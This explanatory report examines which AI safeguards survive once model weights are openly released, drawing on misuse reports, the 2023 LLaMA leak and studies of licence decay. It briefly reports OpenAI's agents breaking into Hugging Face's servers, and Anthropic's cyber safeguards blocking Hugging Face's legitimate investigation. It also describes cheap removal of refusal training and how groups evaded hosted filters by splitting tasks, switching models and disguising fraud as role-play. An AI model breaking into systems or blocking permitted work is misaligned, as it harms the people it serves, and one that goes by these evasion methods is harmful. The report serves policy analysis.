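# Safeguards that cannot be implemented once model weights are openly released

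## What a developer controls before and after it publishes a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, so anyone who has them can run the model. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a hosted model, which means Anthropic keeps the weights private. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

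A developer that hosts its model can screen requests, watch for abuse, ban users and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people run. Governments have hesitated to restrict publication because it has benefits that hosting cannot match. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor open models and respond as they improve, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026).

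### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token, or short fragment, at a time. A program splits the text so far into tokens, converts them into numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights in a long, fixed series of calculations. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at any one step, according to a table of models from the research institute Epoch AI.

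Running an open-weight model takes the file of weights, a program to run it, and computers with enough memory to hold it. Anyone can supply the program and the computers. A company can run a downloaded model on its own machines or rented ones, or pay a firm such as Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models from many developers. The filters, logs and user accounts around a hosted model are separate programs, and the model runs just as well without them.

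Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. At each step, the training program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. A hospital can use fine-tuning to adapt a model to medical notes, and someone else can use it to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which removing refusals from a large Llama 2 model cost less than $200 of computing.

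People often call downloadable models "open source", usually inaccurately. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that sets few conditions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that most people who use the term carefully do not count Meta's Llama models as open source, because Meta publishes code for running them but not for training them, and its licence is restrictive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code. The missing data and code matter a good deal for science but much less for safeguards, since the weights alone are enough to run a model, alter it and pass it on.

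### The range of release

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Google never let outsiders use its Flamingo model. Midjourney offers version 7 of its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic sells access to Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through an API without releasing the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are free to download. BigScience published the data and code for its model BLOOM along with the weights, under a licence that limits its use. Some developers publish everything with no limits on use.

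A developer can also vet its users at more than one of these points. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Both are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A developer can offer one model with different safeguards to different users only while it controls the servers, because once it publishes the weights, security researchers and criminals can download the same file.

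For safeguards, the important distinction is between letting users fine-tune a model through an API and letting them download its weights. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, developers keep a degree of operational control over a hosted model because they can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. They have none of these options for a downloaded copy.

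A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot undo their publication. Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Meta could publish its weights next year, but it cannot take back Llama 4, because even if every download site deleted the files, the copies on other people's machines would still work. So a developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is gives up less by hosting it first than by publishing it first, although researchers and users who need the weights have to wait.

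### Where a safeguard runs, and who can switch it off

Most safeguards can be sorted by where they run and who can switch them off. A deployment-side safeguard works around the model while people use it. For example, a filter that screens requests runs on the server, so whoever controls the server controls the filter. An in-model safeguard is part of the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a safeguard of this kind.

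Both questions are necessary because the same safeguard can be in the same place but under different control. Toh and Jain describe an experiment in which researchers removed a hosted model's refusal training through the developer's own fine-tuning API. That safeguard was in the weights, as it is in a downloaded model. But the hosted model's weights stayed on the developer's servers, so the developer could detect the attack and cut off the attacker, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

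The table applies the two questions to ten common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it runs | Who can switch it off after publication | Does it survive publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate programs on the server | Whoever runs the copy, by leaving them out | Not at all |
| Usage logs | On the server | Whoever runs the copy | Not at all: the developer sees no requests |
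| Rate limits (caps on requests per user) | On the server | Whoever runs the copy | Not at all: only hardware limits use |
| Identity checks | In the account system, before access | Anyone who passes the file on | Not at all, once a copy circulates |
| Account bans | In the account system | Nobody needs to: a copy works without an account | Not at all |
| Usage licence | In law, on no machine | Nobody, but users can ignore it | Partly: the terms still apply, but enforcement is weak |
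| Refusal training | In the weights | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | Partly: until someone trains it away |
| Filtered training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Anyone able to teach the model what it lacks | Partly: harder to undo than refusal training |
| Watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output) | Usually in the program that generates the output, sometimes in the weights | Whoever runs the copy | Partly: only where it lies in the weights |
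| Shutdown | On the server | Each holder decides for their own copy | Not at all |

The six safeguards that fail completely all depend on the developer's servers or accounts. None of the ten survives fully, though filtered training data comes closest. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, but the model may also lose useful abilities. The licence is unusual because it is a legal restriction rather than a technical one. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

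"Not at all" in the table means that the developer can no longer enforce the safeguard, though others may still apply one. A firm that hosts open-weight models can run its own filters and keep logs, and a bank that installs a model for its staff will probably do both. Users who dislike those controls can switch to another host or run the model on their own machine, so the controls work mainly on people who aren't trying to avoid them.

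It is less clear how many people will try to remove the safeguards. Ordinary users often lack the skill or motive, as Bengio and colleagues point out. For these users, the New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos goes too far when he calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, since one capable person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model with its refusals removed.

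### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks became common practice after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which a company must apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a risk threshold, meaning a set level of capability or risk. Nearly all frameworks set a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction and another for cyberattacks. In Zhang's example, a model that crosses a low threshold might go only to verified users, while one that crosses a high threshold might not be released to the public at all. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model in this way because of its cyber abilities.

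Most of these rules fit hosted models better than open-weight ones because of the responses they require. Toh and Jain note that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond to rising capability with stronger security and deployment controls. The deployment controls are largely the server-side safeguards in the table. Security here mainly means protecting the weights from theft, which makes no sense once the developer has given them away. Anthropic and OpenAI also prefer to keep their strongest models hosted, so they had little reason to write rules for releasing the weights.

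A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer intermediate ways to respond to a worrying capability. A host can add a filter, restrict access to vetted customers or slow the rollout, and can reverse these decisions later. A publisher can strengthen the safeguards built into the weights before release, or decide not to release them. Zhang observes that governments have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to do so. That decision also requires more confidence in test results than current methods provide.

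The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to its AI Act, covers both open and closed models. Because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, the code directs their developers towards pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the models, according to Özcan and colleagues. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

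### Why developers publish weights

Developers lose so much control when they publish a model's weights that they need good reasons to do it. One is research. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities and small companies study a model, test it for flaws and build on it without paying that much. Another is privacy, because users who run the model locally can keep sensitive data off other people's servers. A third is local adaptation, which matters most to people whom the large companies serve badly. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages and for narrow tasks such as legal drafting.

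Competition also plays a part, because a developer that cannot beat the leading hosted models can still attract users by being cheaper and easier to adapt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, and reports evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

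Supporters of open weights also make a security argument. In a letter of July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. Hugging Face had an example from the same month. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, its staff wanted AI help to investigate, but the safeguards on Anthropic's hosted models mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that he thought the opposite at least as likely.

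### How close open-weight models are to the best hosted ones

By most measures, open-weight models are months behind hosted ones. The loss of control would matter little if the gap were years. The usual method takes an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and counts the days since a hosted model first scored as high. Using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of the count. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

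Epoch AI's index put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025, so the gap is not obviously closing and may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months, because American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips and American developers have made it harder to train new models on the outputs of theirs.

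For misuse, cyber ability matters more than an average over all subjects, and here the estimates run somewhat longer:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with six to ten months through most of 2025.
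- *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, puts the lag on benchmarks at about eight months.

All these numbers need some caution. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities open models have caught up on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by a factor of almost two. It notes, though, that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose poorer service may exaggerate the difference. If that factor applied to Raschka's index, Kimi's 93 days would become about six months.

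Six months is still a short time for a safeguard to hold. If a hosted model's filters block some dangerous use, a downloadable model without those filters will probably be able to do the same thing within a year. A model can also do damage without matching the leading models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

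## Filters, monitoring and account bans

Filters, usage monitoring and account bans are deployment-side safeguards, so they work only when requests pass through computers or accounts whose operator has chosen to run them. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own computers without these safeguards.

### One harmful request on a hosted model

When someone asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily, the request comes through an account, so the host knows how the user pays, how long they have been a customer and roughly where they connect from.

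An input filter scores each request before it reaches the model. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, in this case dangerous biology. If the score is above a cut-off, the service refuses the request without running the model. Choosing the cut-off is hard because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of ten million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A lower cut-off would catch a few more harmful requests but block many more harmless ones, such as questions from biology students.

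If the request passes the input filter, the model answers it or refuses because of its training. An output filter scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Hosts use both filters because a harmless-looking request can lead to a visibly harmful answer.

The service also logs the request, the answer, the account and the time. Some business customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the host does not keep their text, so the later steps have much less data to use for those customers.

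Monitoring software searches the logs of an account's history for patterns, and staff look at the most worrying cases. They can find misuse that a filter cannot, since a person can spread a project over many conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. If the reviewers conclude that someone is misusing the model, the host closes the account, looks for others that share its payment details or connections, and may warn other companies or the police. Its engineers can then use the case to retrain the filters. The improvement reaches every user at once because they all use the same servers.

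### The same request on a downloaded copy

When someone runs an openly released model on their own computer, it calculates its answers just as it would on the developer's servers, and it may still refuse a request if nobody has trained the refusals away. But there is no filter unless the user installs one, and any log is a file on the user's own disk, which nobody reviews. The developer has no account to close and learns nothing that could improve its next filter.

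Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also cannot trace an incident back to its source. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Z.ai publishes weights itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Someone who tries fifty versions of a forbidden request on a hosted service leaves fifty records and will probably attract attention. With a downloaded copy of the model, they can try as often as they like and nobody sees the attempts. Even safeguards built into the weights therefore have to withstand more attempts after release.

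### What Anthropic learned from one blocked request

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which nearly all of these steps took place. In May 2026, the company's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. The virus can cause severe pain for weeks and has no licensed treatment. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

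The filter blocked every exchange connected with the application. Staff investigated anyway because the combination of subject and institute worried them. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI developers and governments. It also used the findings to improve its safeguards.

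The platform's operator returned within days of the ban. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform under new identities and had changed it to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped to edit some of the results. So the ban caused a short interruption at most. The investigation was more useful, because Anthropic learned who wanted its models for this work, how they got access and what they did once banned.

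Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers seek out its models for work with both peaceful and dangerous uses. It does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and it says the cases do not show that an attack is near. It also says that laboratory tests of models cannot show that anyone would use the models' abilities for weapons, and it presents the cases as the real-world evidence that such tests cannot provide. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* instead applied that caveat to the cases. The evidence comes from a single company that sells hosted models and has an interest in showing that hosting works, but a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out the operator's return.

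If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, its developer would have known almost nothing about their use of it. It could have counted downloads, but the count would not have distinguished a virologist from a student. It would not have seen the grant application, the name of the institute or the links between dozens of users. It might have found out years later from a published paper, or sooner if another company had warned it. Anthropic knew where the platform sent the questions that Claude refused, partly because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code. The developer of a downloaded model that answered those questions would not have had this source of information.

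In another case in the report, a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, so the consultant lost Claude's help with engineering. The ban had no effect on the surveillance because the finished platform runs on local models on the customer's premises.

### Safeguards that someone else controls

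Some safeguards are harder to classify because the developer provides them but somebody else decides whether to use them. One example is a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a classifier that scores requests and answers much like a hosted service's filters but is published as a separate download. A hospital that installs an open-weight model can put a guard model in front of it and adjust the guard so that it doesn't block ordinary questions about overdoses. The developer can publish the two together and recommend using both, but it cannot stop somebody who wants harmful answers from running the model without the guard.

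Publishing a guard also has a drawback for the honest deployers who rely on it, because outsiders can study it in private for as long as they like. A host can keep its filters secret and change them overnight. Deployers are still better off with a published guard than with no filter at all.

A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can filter and log requests and ban users, as Anthropic does. This matters most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Most other people who want to use such a model will probably have to go through a host.

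When someone else hosts an open-weight model, the host controls the safeguards, and the developer may learn nothing from them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them monitor use and share what they find. The report, which the US standards agency NIST published in March as AI 800-4, gives several reasons why companies share so little. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and business customers often have contracts that promise them privacy. Some hosts may not monitor for misuse. One participant in NIST's workshops said that many organisations do not check whether people use fine-tuned models to produce child sexual abuse material.

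When a host offers fine-tuning, the customer supplies training examples, and the host's computers change the weights and keep the result. Tse and colleagues note that this can override a hosted model's guardrails, as happened in the experiment that Toh and Jain describe. Even harmless training data sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. But the host can inspect the examples first, test the new version before anyone uses it, keep its filters running and delete the new version if necessary. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded copy has to remember to test it and run the tests itself.

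Watermarks differ from the other safeguards because they don't prevent anything. One common method for text changes how the program picks each token. The program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and slightly raises the chance of picking a token from one of them. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In ordinary text about half the tokens are favoured. If G out of T tokens are, the detector calculates

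z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. For a text of 200 tokens with 130 favoured ones, z is 30 divided by about 7.1, or 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

The program that picks a model's tokens can add a watermark, but anyone with a copy of the weights can use a program that doesn't. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, though Tse and colleagues say that users can remove it with further training or editing. They expect unmarked output to make disinformation cheaper and harder to trace. For text, releasing the weights probably makes less difference than they suggest, because watermarks are weak on hosted models too. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that hostile users can easily remove them from text. Text watermarks mainly identify writing whose author didn't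 try to hide its origin, and honest users of a downloaded model can still add them.

### What a developer can still observe

A developer can still learn something about how people use its published weights. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at modified versions that people share publicly, abuse of comparable hosted models, and warnings from other organisations.

Modified versions that people share publicly are the easiest to monitor. A developer can search a site such as Hugging Face for models derived from its own, download them, test whether they still refuse harmful requests and ask the site to remove the worst. Some developers also try to build a fingerprint into the weights, a hidden signal that identifies the original model. According to Tse and colleagues, fingerprints are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only where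 a model came from, not how people use it. CBS News counted the "abliterated" models on the site, which are versions with their refusals removed. The count shows that removing refusals is common, but it doesn't show how many people use each model, and it leaves out versions that people keep to themselves.

Abuse of hosted models gives a rough idea of what people probably do with downloaded ones. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The developer of a similar open-weight model could reasonably guess that groups like these use its model too. It may also run a hosted version with its own logs. But a host's logs are not a fair sample of users, because filters and bans drive away those a developer of open-weight models most needs to know about. The operator of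 the chikungunya platform, for example, redirected its biology questions so that they would no longer reach Claude. Hosted logs therefore probably understate the misuse of downloaded models, by an unknown amount.

Warnings from other organisations depend on somebody noticing the misuse and knowing whom to tell. Rao and colleagues found neither reliable. There is no central body for reporting AI incidents, each public database uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that most tracked incidents are ones that reached the news.

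The report quotes a participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". It adds that reviewing their use takes continuing resources, and that there may be no central organisation to do it. The report summarises expert opinion from three workshops in 2025 and 87 publications, none later than June of that year, and does not measure how much misuse goes unseen. Most of the obstacles it lists, such as cost, privacy and the lack of agreed methods, also affect hosted models.

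### How much hosted filters achieve

Supporters of open weights can object that publication gives up less than it seems to, because hosted filters often fail. Anthropic's report contains plenty of evidence for this:

- An Iranian group used Claude to develop malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller tasks.
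- The safeguards blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for missiles, but not all. The group went on to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success.
- A customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
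- A Chinese company ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

These cases show that skilled and persistent people can get past hosted filters, but not how often they do. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, does not say how many harmful requests its filters stopped, and cannot count misuse it did not detect. The cases are therefore poor evidence that hosted filters are useless.

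These cases also show what a host can do after its filters fail. Anthropic eventually found all four groups because it still had the logs and accounts, and it could then ban them and improve its safeguards. A developer cannot do any of this with a copy of a model that someone has downloaded. Comparisons of refusal rates alone miss this difference.

Even when filters don't stop people, they can reduce the quality of the help those people get. In another case from the report, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible given the models' age. A developer cannot limit suspicious users to its weaker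 models once its strongest one is available to download.

A better version of the objection is that people can switch to other models. The operator who lost access to Claude for biology questions quickly found other models to answer them. If a downloadable model of similar ability is available, the filters on a hosted model will mostly inconvenience people who don't know about the downloadable one or can't run it. Supporters of open weights are right that this makes hosted filters less valuable. But publishing a strong model also weakens every other company's filters, and any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do, should include that effect.

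Hosting does not fully contain a model's abilities. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, which is known as distillation. It attributes 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not transfer with the abilities. Alibaba and Moonshot, which is also among the accused, both publish weights, so if Anthropic is right, some abilities that it keeps behind filters may end up in models that anyone can download. The accusations come from a competitor that says it was the victim.

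Filters have a further weakness in biology, where a vaccine developer and a weapons programme can ask the same question. Anthropic's filter rarely interrupted two researchers in its report who worked on toxins, because it was designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons and their work involved new compounds. A stricter filter would have blocked many legitimate scientists, just as Anthropic's cyber safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas. It now believes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. These require a host to check who its users are and keep some record of what they do.

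## Deciding who may have the model

Anthropic can limit its models' most advanced biological abilities to trusted users because it sets the rule on who may use them and runs the login system that keeps everyone else out. Once a model's weights are published, the rule still applies to every copy, but the login system protects only the server.

### Licences, gates, identity checks and regional blocks

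A usage licence lets people copy and run a model on certain conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 includes an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses that also applies to models built from Llama. Terms vary a lot, even among one developer's models. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Alibaba released three of its Qwen2.5 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but limited a smaller one to non-commercial use.

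Most developers attach no such conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that about 21% of the models had a custom licence or a separate policy that restricts use. Another 19% were Qwen models, most of them under permissive licences. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but the descriptions don't mention it. Custom licences were more common a few years ago. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traces the change to DeepSeek, which replaced its own licence with the permissive MIT licence when it released R1. Many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0.

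To enforce a licence against someone who ignores it, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and sue them in a court whose orders they will obey. With downloaded weights, the developer usually fails at the first step because it cannot see how people use their copies. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. Licences do work on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, though such companies were never the main worry. A bank that reads a licence forbidding some product, for example, will probably not build it.

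A gated download requires the user to log in to a site such as Hugging Face, accept the terms and sometimes fill in a form. The developer approves the request, either automatically or after reviewing it, and the site then lets that account download the files. The gate has no effect once the files are downloaded, because the program that runs the model doesn't check which account downloaded them. The user can copy the files to a colleague's disk or upload them elsewhere, and anyone who gets them that way can run the model without going through the approval process.

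*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of Swiss models, describes a gate of this kind, which records that each user has agreed to the acceptable-use policy. The record could later help show that a user knew the terms. But the models are under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution, so anyone could lawfully offer the same files on another site with no gate.

A developer can make a gate stricter by checking identity, asking for a company registration or a passport instead of accepting whatever the applicant types. This deters people who don't want their name on record. However, the check covers only the first recipient, not anyone they pass the file to. If a copy leaks, the developer has a list of suspects but can't tell whose copy it was if every recipient got identical files.

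Regional blocks deny access based on a person's internet address, billing country or nationality. A hosted service can apply them to every request, although users can often get around them by routing traffic through another country. For weights, the block applies only at download, and one person in a permitted country can pass the file to anyone. Some regional limits have hardly any technical barrier. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, grants no rights to people and companies based in the European Union. This keeps large European companies away, but the licence doesn't stop the model from running in Europe.

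### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta tried to limit who could have its first LLaMA models, which it announced in February 2023. It offered them for non-commercial research only and reviewed applications from academics, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case.

About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also supplies it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading. Within another week, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

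The leak most likely came from someone Meta had approved, so better defences around Meta's own servers would probably not have helped. Each additional person approved makes a leak more likely. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking the file, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the file stays private 98% of the time with 20 recipients, 37% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 5,000. The real chances are unknown and differ from person to person, but a programme that serves a whole research community probably gives the file to too many people to keep it secret.

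Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that models like LLaMA, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses, under a licence with an acceptable-use policy, instead of returning to stricter access controls. Meta still had rules on how people could use the model, but it largely stopped controlling who could have it.

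Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, as happens with restricted medical databases. The LLaMA leak is the obvious objection. The proposal is more plausible for a few dozen institutions than for thousands, and more plausible still if the weights stay on a secure computer that users connect to, though that is really a form of hosting.

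### Llama and the Chinese military

The allegations of Chinese military use of Llama that Özcan and colleagues cite come from a November 2024 Reuters report. Researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight Llama model to answer military questions and named it ChatBIT. Reuters learned of it from the researchers' own paper.

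Meta's policy director Molly Montgomery told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That was correct, but the researchers already had the model and could keep running it without Meta's permission.

Transformer asked Meta how it enforces the policy and how often. Meta did not reply, and Transformer found no public case of enforcement, though Meta may have sent private warnings. Transformer calls the policies "theatre". That is a fair description of their effect on a foreign army, but it is too strong if it means they affect nobody, since companies do follow licences.

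Meta also argued that one outdated American model mattered little when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. That is a reasonable point about marginal risk, and ChatBIT's base model was weak even by 2024 standards. But even if the breach was harmless, the policy did not prevent it, and the same policy would be no more of an obstacle if the model were strong.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let the US military use Llama. Meta could change its usage policy but not who was able to run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, on classified networks without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. Whether that is good or bad depends on one's view of the government, but the developer cannot prevent it either way.

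### How usage terms fade as people modify models

Even people who want to follow a model's licence may not be able to find out what it requires. When somebody fine-tunes a model and uploads the result, the new weights keep most of the original's abilities, but the licence is not carried over automatically. The uploader has to state it again on the new model's page, and so does anyone who modifies that version. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often uploaders do this.

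The researchers collected 2,142,823 public model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and another built from it, through methods such as fine-tuning, compression and merging several models into one. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful or otherwise unwanted uses, and traced 133,812 descendants of these models, up to ten steps away. A program read the licence information on each model's page. Compared with human judgements, 96% of the restrictions it flagged were real, and it found 91% of those present.

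The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share after h steps is proportional to

2^(−h/1.31),

so three steps leave about a fifth of the starting value. The pattern was similar for models descended from Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which restrictions apply to a model. After one step, an outsider could do so for only 38% of models. The figure was about half for the next few steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because from that point at least 80% of models cannot be checked. The loss at the first step probably matters more in practice, since it affects people who use a direct modification of a well-known model.

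Most of the problem is missing information, but some uploaders replace strict terms with looser ones. When somebody merged a restricted model with an unrestricted one, the result had a more permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models were restricted. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the legal trouble that follows when a model with restrictions on AI use has a descendant released under an ordinary software licence. Someone who reads only the descendant's page would think they had permission for uses the original developer forbade.

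The study measured whether people can see the licence terms, not whether they follow them. A model with no licence information may still be under the original terms, and its users may be following them. Users may also ignore restrictions that a model's page repeats in full. The results show that a developer relying on its licence has to deal with many honest users who will never see the terms, as well as deliberate violators. They don't show that people misuse 91% of distant descendants.

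### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer that plans to publish its weights first gives access to a smaller group or through its own servers. OpenAI used an early form in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing cyber risk as its reason for waiting.

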